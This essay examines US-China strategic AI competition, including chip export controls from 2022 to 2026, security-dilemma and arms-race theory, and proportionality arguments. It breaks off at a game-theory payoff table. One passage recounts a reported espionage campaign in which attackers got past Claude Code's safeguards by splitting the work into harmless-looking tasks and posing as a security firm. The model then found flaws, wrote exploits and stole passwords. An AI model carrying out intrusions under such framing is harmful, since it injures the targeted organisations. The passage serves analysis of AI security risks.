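# Strategic AI competition between states: a rational response to real threats, or fuel for an arms race?

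## The measures in dispute and the terms of the argument

Strategic AI competition is the effort by governments to gain or keep an advantage over rival states in artificial intelligence (AI). The United States and China are the main competitors, since their companies build most of the world's most capable AI systems. To strengthen their own AI industries, governments pay for research, approve power stations and try to attract data-centre developers. They also pass laws that limit what a rival's companies may buy, learn or use. The dispute is mostly about these laws. Defenders hold that a state has good reason to keep the means to build and use advanced AI from a rival's armed forces and spies. Critics hold that each restriction gives the rival a reason to impose its own and to build more, until both states are less safe than before.

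On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued a new rule on AI chips as President Donald Trump set off for China to meet President Xi Jinping. The rule concerns remote access, which means renting the use of chips in a data centre abroad instead of importing the chips. US law already required a licence to sell the most powerful chips to China, but Chinese companies could rent the same chips from data centres in places such as Malaysia. In its announcement BIS (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, gave the purpose as stopping companies from using third countries to get round existing restrictions. (BIS now writes of "super intelligence" chips, by which it means chips already on sale. Researchers use the word superintelligence for AI far more capable than humans at almost all intellectual work.)

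Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, called the rule economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction", meaning the application of one country's law to conduct in others, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Both this description and Washington's description of the rule as a repair fit its text. The rule closes a gap in an older policy, partly by requiring a US licence before a company in Thailand or Brazil can receive the chips.

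Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the rule took effect. It was their third meeting of the year. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* describes it as warm, though the chip dispute stayed open. The rule also followed domestic pressure on Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick over reports that his department had ignored the smuggling of AI chips to China.

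### Three kinds of measure

An export control is a rule that forbids sending listed goods or technology abroad, or to listed users, without a government licence. The leading example is the US licence requirement for advanced AI chips bound for China, and parallel controls cover the machines that make such chips.

Rules on data flows limit which information about a country's people, companies or government may leave it, and which foreigners may handle it. In October 2026 two Chinese ministries proposed to ban the export of large AI models that are trained on China's "core data" and offered as services, according to the law firm Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026). Core data is the most sensitive class in Chinese law and covers matters such as national security and vital parts of the economy. The ministries proposed the ban presumably because a model can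 retain traces of its training data, which a foreign user might then recover in part. They put it in a catalogue of technologies that exporters may not send abroad, which makes it an export control as well as a data rule, and the categories overlap in this way fairly often.

Protecting infrastructure means keeping a rival's equipment, software or companies out of systems a country depends on, such as telephone networks, power grids and data centres. In November 2022, for instance, the US telecommunications regulator stopped authorising new equipment from the Chinese manufacturers Huawei and ZTE for sale.

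Data and infrastructure rules mostly govern what a state keeps at home or lets in. Most of the argument is about chip controls, because they limit what a rival can build on its own territory.

### US chip controls, 2022 to 2026

Many of the steps below involve Nvidia, the US company that designs most of the world's AI chips.

- On 7 October 2022 BIS, in *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), announced licence requirements for sending China advanced chips and the tools to make them, and gave military modernisation and human-rights abuses as the reasons.
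- On 17 October 2023 BIS, in *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023), changed the test for which chips need a licence and extended the rules to more countries and to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies.
- On 2 December 2024 the agency revised and widened its controls on chipmaking equipment and on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that feeds an AI chip, according to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024), a law firm's summary.
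- In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have sorted the whole world into tiers for chip licences and put controls on the trained parameters, or weights, of some AI models.
- In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, after protests from industry and allied governments, as another law firm recounts in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).
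- Between April and August 2025 the US government first demanded a licence for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China, and then let sales resume in return for 15 per cent of the revenue.
- In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell approved Chinese customers the H200, a far more powerful chip than the H20, with 25 per cent of the proceeds going to the US government.
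- On 16 November 2026 BIS issued the remote-access rule, which also requires licences for most shipments of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil and formally cancels the AI Diffusion Rule, according to The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), a legal directory's briefing.

Morrison Foerster's lawyers say the controls have clearly expanded over the long term, though "in fits and starts", and that seems right. The controls first covered chips and tools, then memory, and then the use of chips already installed in someone else's data centre, but the willingness to maintain them has risen and fallen.

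The reversals of 2025 are hard to explain as either a response to a military threat or a move in an arms race. If officials thought that every advanced chip in China was a military danger, taking a share of Nvidia's revenue would not reduce it. It would also be odd for them to allow sales to China if they thought they were in an arms race with it. A third view explains the sales better. In December 2024 the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington research institute, published a survey of American opinion on AI exports, based on dozens of interviews. It describes a camp that favours "diffusion", the rapid spread of US technology abroad. This camp argues that lost sales push other countries to build their own supply chains. It cites US controls on commercial satellites, which may have helped foreign space industries grow at American expense.

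### Why chips became the main target

Training and running AI models takes engineers, data, electricity and compute, the processing power that specialised chips supply, mostly in large data centres. Hindustan Times' *China’s AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips* rates China as equal to or ahead of the United States in engineering talent and access to energy, but at least ten years behind in making the best chips. China's leading AI companies still use Nvidia hardware to train their flagship models, although officials encourage them to buy Chinese. A government looking for the input whose loss would hurt China most would therefore choose chips.

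The United States could also hope to cut off the supply of these chips, because so few companies make them. Nvidia's designs go mainly to one manufacturer, TSMC in Taiwan, and TSMC relies on the Dutch company ASML, the only commercial supplier of the machines that print the finest circuits. A chokepoint is a step in a supply chain with so few suppliers that a state controlling them can cut others off. The United States does not own TSMC or ASML, but both depend on American technology, and BIS claims authority over some foreign-made goods on that basis.

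Chips are also convenient to control because they are physical objects. Inspectors can count them and stop a crate at a border, and regulators can set numerical thresholds for which ones need a licence. But these thresholds need updating. The 2022 rule covered a chip only if it both processed data very fast and exchanged it very quickly with other chips, so Nvidia sold Chinese customers versions with slower connections. In 2023 BIS dropped the connection test and added a limit on performance density, roughly a chip's processing power divided by its area. Nvidia designed the H20 to fit under the new limits.

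Model weights are much harder to police because anyone who has the file can copy and send it. The AI Diffusion Rule would have controlled some weights anyway, but the November 2026 rule repealed that control.

Remote access weakens the argument that chip controls are convenient to enforce. A company in China can use a chip in Malaysia over a network, so the chip never crosses a forbidden border. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) treats the November rule as new regulatory ground because it extends beyond shipments to the sale of computing power. Regulators now have to learn who a data centre's customers are and who owns those customers, which is much harder than counting shipments.

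### Security dilemma, arms race, and two models of conflict

In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes to protect itself make another less safe, and the other responds in kind. The political scientist John Herz coined the term in 1950. This can happen even when neither state wants a fight. One state strengthens its army because it cannot be sure of its neighbour, the neighbour strengthens its own in response, and the first state takes this as confirmation of its fears.

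Chip controls fit this picture imperfectly because they protect one state by weakening the other, whereas in the standard case the harm to the neighbour is a side effect of self-protection. BIS wrote in *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China's Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024) that the aim was to "further impair" China's ability to make chips for advanced weapons and AI. Defenders answer that the controls target military use, not ordinary trade. But the chips are dual-use, meaning they have both civilian and military uses, so an observer in Beijing cannot easily tell a limit on China's weapons from a limit on its economy.

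An arms race is a competitive build-up that each side pursues largely because the other does. Two states that expand their armies for unrelated reasons are not in an arms race, however fast the armies grow.

In the 1970s, the political scientist Robert Jervis compared two rival accounts of why conflicts grow, the spiral model and the deterrence model. In the spiral model, states that want only security mistake each other's precautions for aggression. The usual example is Europe before 1914. In the deterrence model, an ambitious state meets too little resistance and takes more, as Germany did in the 1930s. The models lead to opposite advice because reassurance calms a frightened rival but encourages an ambitious one.

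An arms race can arise under either model, so proof that two states are racing would not show which one describes them. Angry statements from a ministry don't settle the question either. We would expect a government that feels cornered to threaten countermeasures, as China did in November, but we would expect the same from one testing how firmly Washington will hold. Better evidence would come from how China acts when the United States relaxes a control. Easing should calm the rivalry somewhat if fear drives it, but if ambition does, Beijing should take the chips and continue as before.

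Commentators also use the word "spiral" more loosely. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* quotes Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, as saying after the Shenzhen meeting that China needed to stop "this spiral of additional export controls". But the same article attributes the latest curbs to divisions inside the Trump administration. That would make them a series of US measures with domestic causes, whereas a spiral in Jervis's sense requires each side to be reacting to the other.

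### Whether "arms race" is the right name

The Carnegie Endowment notes that Trump used the phrase "A.I. arms race" soon after his election in 2024, while naming his choices to run the Interior Department and the Environmental Protection Agency. These posts have nothing to do with arms, but they matter to AI because they affect how quickly companies can build power plants and data centres. Many scholars who object to the phrase start from a similar point, that AI is a general-purpose technology that spreads through a whole economy, as electricity did. The defence analyst Paul Scharre argued in 2021 that the label did not fit, partly for this reason and partly because armed forces were then spending too little on AI to count as being in an arms race.

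The objection weakens the claim that everything now being built is a response to a rival state. Technology companies buy chips to sell software and advertising, and would still buy a great many if the rival did not exist. BIS has had to recognise this in its November rule, which exempts computing used only for commercial recommender systems, the programs that choose which video or product a customer sees next.

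Those who keep the label can point to the military uses that BIS listed in its 2023 release, including battle planning, radar and electronic warfare. They can add that steel and aircraft engines were also general-purpose goods, and states raced with them. Part of the dispute is about timing. According to the Carnegie Endowment, Americans who want tight control of AI exports often expect sudden breakthroughs within a few years, which could give whoever gets there first a large lead in power over everyone else. Those who favour diffusion sometimes expect the technology to spread through the economy over decades. "Race" is a fair word if the breakthroughs are sudden, but gradual change has no finishing line, and the advantage goes to the country that uses AI most widely.

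By the definition above, whether this is an arms race depends on how much of each government's effort would continue if the other stopped. Most commercial investment would probably continue. Governments would probably drop nearly all of the controls, because a chip control has no purpose without a rival. It may therefore make sense to speak of an arms race in restrictions while doubting that there is one in AI as a whole.

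### Where the two sides part

Defenders and critics of the measures disagree on five questions, and a person can side with the defenders on one and the critics on another.

The US and Chinese governments disagree about whether the threats are real. Since 2022, the US Bureau of Industry and Security has cited weapons, military planning and the surveillance of Chinese citizens, while Chinese ministries reply that the United States stretches "national security" to cover ordinary commerce.

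Even if the threat is real, the controls protect against it only if they work, and the evidence on that is mixed. Industry insiders told the Hindustan Times that smuggled chips fall far short of what China's AI companies need for training, but one of those companies, DeepSeek, is training its next flagship model on Huawei's chips.

Whether the controls provoke China depends on whether it imposes its own restrictions and builds its own capacity because of what the United States does, or would have done much the same anyway. Even clear evidence of provocation would not settle the argument, since a government might accept some provocation in exchange for a control that works.

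Critics and defenders disagree about whether these measures raise the risk of war. Critics fear that a state that expects to fall permanently behind may be tempted to act while it still can, and that the stronger state may consider attacking to stop its rival from becoming stronger later. This worry is more than theoretical because the best chips are made in Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. Defenders think that weakness in the face of an ambitious rival is the greater danger.

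One dispute is whether a lead in AI helps or harms safety. The concern is that developers will release systems that people can misuse for catastrophic ends or fail to control. A country well ahead could in principle slow down and test its systems without losing its lead. The Carnegie Endowment reports the argument that tight control would leave fewer competitors at the front, and so more room for caution. It adds that competition between the United States and China already gives both countries stronger reasons to cut corners.

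## The case that the measures answer real threats

The case for keeping advanced chips from China does not depend on showing that China wants a war, or even that it is racing to build the most powerful AI. In its strongest form it starts from uncertainty and runs in five steps:

1. A state cannot verify what a rival intends to do with its power.
2. Advanced AI adds to military and cyber power.
3. The United States and its allies control the supply of the compute that advanced AI needs, at least for now.
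4. If they wait for proof of harm before they act, that control will no longer be worth much.
5. Denying the rival compute is therefore rational even if the rival is not racing.

Each step has prominent defenders, though none of them sets out the whole argument in this order. The conclusion also needs a premise missing from the list, that denial does less harm than it prevents. Chris McGuire, who worked on technology policy in the Biden White House, comes closest to supplying it in the Council on Foreign Relations' 2026 podcast *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working*. He recalls that officials in 2021 and 2022 disagreed about whether AI would keep improving as developers added compute. Some were certain it would, while he thought it a strong possibility. They supported export controls anyway, because they expected a good return on the policy "no matter what". That follows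 if the controls do little harm even when AI improves less than expected. Critics think they do substantial harm either way, for example through lost sales and Chinese retaliation.

### What a government can know about its rival

American officials usually say they know what China wants, rather than arguing from uncertainty. In *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting to Access America's Most Advanced* (2026), a press release from the House Select Committee on the CCP, chairman John Moolenaar calls China "our foremost enemy" and speaks of keeping chips out of "ill-intentioned hands". The Bureau of Industry and Security says in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that China aims to surpass the military capabilities of the United States and its allies.

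These claims are easier to attack than the argument from uncertainty. Wanting the stronger army is different from planning to use it, and the United States wants the same thing. Uncertainty is harder to answer because a chip works for years, and a buyer can copy a trained model and keep it indefinitely. A government that allows a sale therefore has to guess the intentions of future leaders as well as present ones.

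It is also uncertain who will use the chips. China's policy of military-civil fusion aims to have companies, universities and the armed forces share technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote in 2023 that this makes it much harder for the US government and exporters to identify sales that will serve only civilian ends. Jake Sullivan, who was Biden's national security adviser, goes further in a Foreign Affairs essay. He claims that China has "no meaningful separation between the military and civilian realms" and that civilian breakthroughs therefore flow directly to the national security agencies.

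That is probably too strong. Elsa Kania and Lorand Laskai, who studied the policy for a Washington think tank in 2021, argued that Americans often mistake its ambitions for accomplishments. However, private companies do now seem to supply the Chinese military with AI. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology examined nearly 3,000 AI-related contracts the military awarded in 2023 and 2024. State-owned defence groups were still the leading suppliers, but many of the winners were young private companies.

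Even if military-civil fusion doesn't work smoothly, a seller has reason to worry if Chinese officials can demand a company's technology when they want it. But Beijing can reason the same way about the United States, whose government also buys AI from private companies and can legally direct their production in an emergency. Uncertainty about intentions gives each state a reason to fear the other, so it cannot show that one is the threat and the other is only responding.

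### AI in the Chinese armed forces

Advanced chips could strengthen an army through supercomputers and, more recently, through AI models. Scientists use supercomputers to simulate nuclear explosions or the flow of air around a hypersonic missile. In 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security stated that China was already using advanced chips and supercomputers to make military decisions faster and more accurate, and to improve its autonomous systems. The bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) refers to "extensive United States government consideration" of the matter, much of which presumably rests on classified material.

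Public records give a partial check. Reuters reviewed hundreds of Chinese research papers, patents and procurement records, and reported in October 2025 that a dozen military tenders from that year mentioned DeepSeek models. It also found patent applications in which researchers linked to the military described using Nvidia's A100, a chip that has needed a US licence for sale to China since 2022. Reuters could not establish whether the researchers had obtained the chips before the restriction. Nvidia replied that small quantities of old, second-hand products raised no security concern.

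A tender is a request to suppliers, so these records show what parts of the Chinese military wanted to buy, but not whether the systems arrived or worked. A dozen is a small number for an organisation of about two million people, although the most sensitive purchases would not appear in public notices. The evidence suggests that the Chinese military is trying to use AI models and that some of its researchers have had Nvidia hardware, but it is unknown how much stronger this has made the military.

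The Pentagon assessed in its December 2025 report to Congress that China expects to be able to fight and win a war over Taiwan by the end of 2027. That is a good reason to take Chinese military power seriously, but the assessment covers ships, missiles and much else, and doesn't isolate AI's contribution.

Much of the claim that AI adds to military power therefore rests on a forecast. McGuire expected AI to take over the logistical decisions behind a war, make better battlefield decisions than commanders, and eventually pilot vehicles. He presents these to the Council on Foreign Relations as consequences of the technology's expected growth, and in 2022 they could have been little more than predictions. A forecast can be a sound basis for policy, but the case for the controls then depends on evidence of how fast AI is improving as well as evidence of what China's generals are doing.

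### AI and cyberattacks

The evidence on cyberattacks is better. In November 2025 Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, disclosed an espionage campaign it had detected two months earlier. The attackers used Claude Code, a tool that lets Claude write and run software, against about thirty organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. They broke into a few of them.

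The attackers got past the model's safeguards by dividing the work into small tasks that looked harmless and by telling the model it was helping a security company test defences. The model then looked for weaknesses in the targets' systems, wrote code to exploit them, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six decision points in each attack. The attackers had to check the model's results, which sometimes included passwords that did not work or public information presented as a secret discovery.

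Anthropic said with "high confidence" that the attackers were a group sponsored by the Chinese state. It published little of its evidence, which several security researchers complained about at the time, and outsiders cannot verify the attribution. The estimate of the AI's share of the work is also Anthropic's own. Anthropic had the logs, but it also promotes its models for cyber defence, which gives it some interest in a striking account of AI attacks.

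Government tests support the claim about what such systems can do. In April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a state body that tests frontier models (the most capable models at a given time), reported on Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. In one test, the model attempted a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, from first reconnaissance to full control. It completed the attack in three of ten attempts, which no earlier model had managed. The simulated network had no staff watching for intruders, so the result is stronger evidence about attacks on poorly defended organisations than on well-defended ones.

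McGuire argues that whoever has the better AI will have the advantage in both attacking and defending networks. The campaign and the test make that more plausible than it was in 2022. They are weaker evidence for chip controls, because the attackers in 2025 used an American company's model over the internet and needed no advanced chips in China. Stricter checks on customers would have done more to stop them than any export licence.

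A defender of the controls can reply that Anthropic was able to notice the campaign and close the accounts because it ran the service. If a Chinese agency used an equally capable Chinese model in a Chinese data centre, no American company could see it. On this view, chip controls make it harder to run the next campaign where nobody outside China can watch.

### The cost of waiting

Until 2022, the United States had mostly accepted that its rivals would get advanced technology a few years late. Sullivan (2022), in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan at the Special Competitive Studies*, called this a "sliding scale" approach, under which the country needed to stay only a couple of generations ahead. He rejected it for foundational technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips, where he said the United States "must maintain as large of a lead as possible". BIS announced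 the first chip controls three weeks later.

The change makes most sense if AI is about to become much more powerful, because a gap of two generations might then matter far more than it used to. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, took this view further than most in November 2024, when it recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to develop AI at least as capable as humans across all intellectual work. Critics dispute the commission's assumption that there is a race to win, but the argument from uncertainty depends only on the weaker claim that a late start would be damaging.

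According to McGuire, five companies produce most of the advanced machines used to make chips. Three are American (Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research), one is Dutch (ASML) and one is Japanese (Tokyo Electron). Because the machines contain US technology, Washington claims authority over chips made with them abroad. The first Trump administration used this authority in 2020 to cut Huawei off from TSMC's factories. The Biden administration then extended it to all of China for certain kinds of chip.

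This power lasts only while China cannot make the machines itself, and it works slowly. McGuire told the Council on Foreign Relations that if the United States sold chips freely and then stopped because AI had become dangerous, the cutoff would take a few years to have an effect, presumably because the chips already delivered would keep running. The Bureau of Industry and Security made a similar point in 2023, when companies asked for more time to prepare for new rules. It replied that six months' notice in 2022 would have let Chinese buyers acquire key chipmaking equipment and stockpile parts for future supercomputers.

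This is a good argument about selling chips but a weaker one about renting them. McGuire concedes that there was once a case for letting Chinese companies train their models on American cloud services, since the provider could shut them off at any time. The government could then wait for evidence, because there would be no lag once it acted. Sebastian Mallaby, who hosts the podcast, doubts that anyone could use this power, because a provider may not know which of its customers are Chinese. A customer can also download a model once it is trained, and cutting off access afterward does not recover it. Waiting is therefore less risky when a company rents chips only to run a model than when it rents them to train one, but the November 2026 rule covers both.

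Using the chokepoint early also has a drawback, because China's own manufacturers gain customers when the country cannot buy foreign chips and tools. One commenter told the Bureau of Industry and Security that the 2022 rule had given China's materials suppliers a significant boost. The bureau accepted that Chinese companies might fill the gaps, but replied that it had aimed the controls at "key gateway items" that China did not make. If China would have built its own industry at the same pace regardless, the United States loses nothing by acting early. But using the chokepoint now will shorten its life if the controls speed that industry up.

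### How many chips an army needs

Critics say armies need very few advanced chips. A missile's guidance system can use old ones, and a headquarters that wants an AI assistant can run it on a few servers. It doesn't have to train the model, because Chinese companies publish good open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and use. If so, a ban on all advanced chips would mainly affect online shops, hospitals and universities, while the army would get the few it needed on the black market.

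A public commenter on the 2022 rule raised a version of this objection, citing research indicating that China's military systems rely mainly on older chips made in China. The Bureau of Industry and Security conceded that this may be true of some weapons, but insisted that advanced chips are critical for hypersonic missiles and for the supercomputers that help design other weapons. This reasoning supports controls on supercomputers better than it supports a ban on chips for commercial AI.

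The rule of November 2026 is a partial concession to the objection. It requires a licence when a data centre gives a Chinese company access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to The National Law Review. Total processing performance is a chip's operations per second multiplied by the length of the numbers it works on. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the threshold at about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips.

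Several hundred such chips would serve a large military staff and could also train a respectable model, if slowly. DeepSeek reported that the final training run of its V3 model, released in December 2024, took 2,048 chips of similar speed a little under two months. On those figures, 750 chips could have completed the run in about five months. McGuire thinks DeepSeek's claimed chip numbers are far too low, and they leave out the experiments that come before a final run. Still, a threshold this high would not stop the Chinese military from using AI. It makes sense only as a limit on training the most capable models, for which leading companies now use a hundred thousand chips or more, and on running them at a very large scale.

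The defence therefore has to rest on frontier training producing general-purpose models. A model that a company trains to write commercial software can also find flaws in other people's software, and the company can later hand it to the military. That makes a civilian company a sensible target for the controls even if it has no military customers today. This argument is a fair answer to the claim that the controls have little to do with military power, but anyone who makes it has to accept that they mostly restrict civilians.

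It also makes the benefit depend on how far behind the controls keep China. Mallaby puts the gap at three to six months, and thinks an army that builds AI into its daily work faster could more than make up for that. McGuire replies that no such advantage could make up for a gap of 18 to 24 months. He adds that if China does apply AI faster, the United States would fall behind as soon as the models were equal.

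### What proportionality would require

A real threat does not justify every measure against it. Courts in many countries consider a restriction proportionate if it has a legitimate aim and serves that aim, no milder measure would work as well, and the gain outweighs the harm.

US export law has a narrower test. According to *AI Export Controls* (Cremean, 2025), a law journal article by a Berkeley law student, regulators must consider how far the technology has developed abroad, how a control would affect its development in the United States, and how well the control would limit its spread. A full test of proportionality would also need to consider harm to civilians abroad and the rival's reaction. Cremean finds that controls on AI hardware might bring marginal short-term benefits but could be counterproductive overall, and she wants any AI control to be narrow.

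Officials give two different aims for the controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) lists particular dangers to prevent, including weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage and "weaponized disinformation". Moolenaar wants to protect America's lead in the AI race, and Sullivan wanted that lead to be as large as possible. A restriction can go further than is needed to prevent a particular danger. But if the aim is the largest possible lead, every data centre that China fails to build counts as a success, and no restriction could be excessive. Defenders who call the controls proportionate would therefore have to give up the second aim.

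One milder measure is to restrict named offenders. In October 2019 the US government barred exports to police bodies in Xinjiang, and to several Chinese AI companies, over the surveillance and mass detention of Uyghurs. Turkel, in *AI, National Security, and the Global Technology Race*, a report for the Hudson Institute, supports strict controls partly because of this repression. He also notes that the 2022 rules instead restricted whole categories of chips, before the government had identified individual companies as bad actors. The older method is appealing in surveillance cases because the government had evidence against the organisations it named and did not need to guess their intentions.

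Another is to sell chips on conditions. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), issued in January, replaced a presumption of denial for the H200 and weaker chips with case-by-case review. The rule requires buyers to screen their customers, exporters to list remote users in China and several other countries, and an independent laboratory to test each shipment. These conditions could reveal an army unit using the chips. They would help much less against the case that worries defenders most, in which a company trains a model lawfully and gives it to the army a year later. Conditional sales are therefore only a partial substitute for denial.

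The November rule has some features of a proportionate measure. It has a high threshold, allows case-by-case licences, and exempts commercial recommender systems. But it burdens companies in five countries that the United States does not regard as enemies. Turkel objected to the AI Diffusion Rule on similar grounds, arguing that it penalised countries with little or no history of diverting chips to China and might drive them to buy from Huawei. His objection has less force against the November rule, which names far fewer countries and whose stated reason is the risk of diversion.

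Whether the gain outweighs the harm is the hardest part to judge. Put roughly, denial is worthwhile if

p × s × H > C

where p is the chance that the rival would otherwise gain a dangerous capability and use it, H is the harm it would do, s is the share of that harm the controls prevent, and C is what the controls cost. Nobody knows these numbers, but the formula shows how the argument can go wrong. If H is large enough, even a tiny p seems to justify almost anything, including an attack on the rival's data centres. What blocks that conclusion is that C can be just as large, because an attack might start the war it was meant to prevent.

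C should also include the rival's reaction, which US officials have treated inconsistently. When warned about Chinese retaliation in 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security replied that such concerns "cannot deter BIS" from protecting national security. ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access to American AI* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Trump suggested Commerce Secretary Lutnick may have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing. Investigators suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company, of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Sullivan now argues on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution that the two countries can compete hard without a conflict if they keep up intensive diplomacy. Such diplomacy would reduce C. It might also keep p down, since p depends partly on how threatened China feels, which the controls also affect.

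## The case that the measures fuel an arms race

Critics of the controls accept the same uncertainty that defenders cite, but they argue that both governments face it, and that this can lead to an arms race even if neither government is aggressive or foolish.

John Herz traced the security dilemma to the lack of any authority above the groups that fear each other. A government that fears its neighbour has no police to call, so it has to protect itself by gathering power. Herz thought the dilemma would arise whether people were peaceful or quarrelsome by nature, because doubt about what others will do is enough to cause it.

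In December 2022 China turned to a higher authority, filing a complaint at the World Trade Organization against the first US chip controls. The US government replied that trade judges should not review national security measures. The organisation's appeals body already had no members, because Washington had blocked new appointments.

### Jervis's four cases

Herz's account does not explain why some neighbours arm against each other while others, such as the United States and Canada, hardly do. Jervis's *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) attributes the difference to two conditions that make the dilemma worse. Charles Glaser's *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (1997) concludes from this that the danger of war rises and falls even though the lack of a world government is constant.

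One condition is an advantage to offence, which exists when it is easier to destroy a neighbour's forces or take its territory than to defend one's own. A small lead then matters a great deal, and a state that waits may lose everything. The other is difficulty in telling offence from defence. A state that builds fixed fortifications protects itself without alarming anyone. It also reveals something about its intentions, since a government planning an invasion would spend the money on something else. Tanks give no such assurance. Together the two conditions produce four cases:

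| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Observers cannot tell offence from defence** | The most dangerous case: states must arm heavily, and arming looks like aggression | A dilemma exists, but states can often be safe without threatening each other much |
| **Observers can tell offence from defence** | No dilemma, though a state may still choose to attack; others can see it preparing | The safest case |

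AI probably belongs in the top row, but it is hard to tell which column it belongs in. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, collect reasons to expect AI to favour offence. It might help an attacker invent biological weapons, or find the submarines and mobile launchers on which nuclear deterrence depends. They also cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could defeat such methods even if a superintelligence devised them. In cyber conflict, an intruder can use a model to find flaws to exploit, and an engineer can use the same model to find and repair them.

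Governments' beliefs about who is ahead in AI matter as much as who is actually ahead, and governments have little to check those beliefs against. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles and that tests of its capabilities are imprecise. Two governments could look at the same models and each conclude that it was falling behind.

Jervis was comparing kinds of weapon, however, and a chip is not a weapon. An observer who sees a new data centre has to work out whether its owner will use it for military purposes before asking whether those purposes are offensive. *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race* (Kot, 2025), an Oxford thesis, treats that first question as a further source of doubt within Jervis's question about offence and defence. Chips should in principle alarm a neighbour less than tanks do, because they have little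 military use on their own. But they can make the neighbour suspicious of every large company in the country, not just the army.

Export controls are just as hard to classify. Kot finds that scholars do not agree on whether a control is defensive, because it keeps critical technology from a foreign power, or offensive, because it holds back that power's own industry. A ban on selling missile guidance systems looks defensive to most people. It is harder to see a ban on commercial AI chips that way when the officials behind it say they want the largest possible lead.

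### Telling civilian use from military use

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe asked in 2023 why states manage to limit some dual-use technologies by agreement but not others. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) summarises their answer, which depends on two features of a technology. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell its military uses from its civilian ones, and integration is how far it has spread through a country's armed forces and economy. When distinguishability is low, inspectors have to look closely to learn anything. When integration is high, close inspection exposes secrets unrelated to the agreement. Limits are therefore most likely to work for a technology that is easy to recognise and not widely used, such as a missile silo. AI in general has the opposite features, since a single data centre might serve both a bank and an air force.

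Kot adds that distinguishability varies by country as well as by technology. Taiwan makes far better chips than China does, but American officials don't regard its factories as a threat. They look at how easily a government could turn civilian technology to military use, which depends on how much control it has over private companies and how closely its civilian and military industries work together.

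The thesis uses this idea to explain the history of US controls. In the 1980s the United States sold China torpedoes, artillery-locating radar and equipment for making shells, because it wanted a counterweight to the Soviet Union. It did not need to distinguish civilian buyers from military ones. After the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989, the United States stopped selling arms to China but continued to sell civilian technology, so it now had to make that distinction. Under a 1996 rule, a civilian buyer in China could import a computer with a performance score of up to 7,000 without a licence, but for a military buyer the limit was 2,000. China was also then giving private businesses more freedom, which made the distinction more believable. As late as 2020, about 98 per cent of US exports to China of goods subject to dual-use controls went without a licence.

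Xi Jinping's policy of military-civil fusion made the distinction harder to believe. The US government at first responded by adding more names to its Entity List of foreign organisations to which exports require a licence. By Kot's count, the number of Chinese organisations listed for supporting military uses rose from 132 in May 2019 to 712 in March 2025. The October 2022 rule went further and required a licence to export advanced chips to any buyer in China.

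This sequence fits the theory, but it is only one case, and relations between the two countries were worsening over the same years. Growing hostility could have produced both the suspicion of Chinese companies and the controls. Kot accepts that distinguishability matters only when two states have opposed military interests, as the arms sales of the 1980s show. Some decisions also had other motives. The main official reason for listing Huawei in 2019 was that it had broken sanctions on Iran, and the thesis suggests that the listing was partly a way to gain leverage in trade talks.

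Still, the thesis shows how a spiral might work. Chinese planners have studied the American defence industry since the late 1990s as both a threat and a model, and scholars whom Kot cites find that the United States mixes public and private defence work more thoroughly than China does. Military-civil fusion partly imitates the American system. If Beijing responds to US controls by drawing its companies closer to the state, they become harder to tell apart from the military, which gives Washington a reason to impose more controls. Kot documents the American side of this spiral in detail but has much less on how Beijing responds to the controls.

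### How a little lost trust can start a race

Suppose two governments must each choose between restraint and racing, without knowing what the other will choose. The numbers below show how well the first government does in each case. The same numbers apply to the rival with the roles swapped.

| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Restrain** | 4 | 0 |
| **Race** | 3 | 2 |

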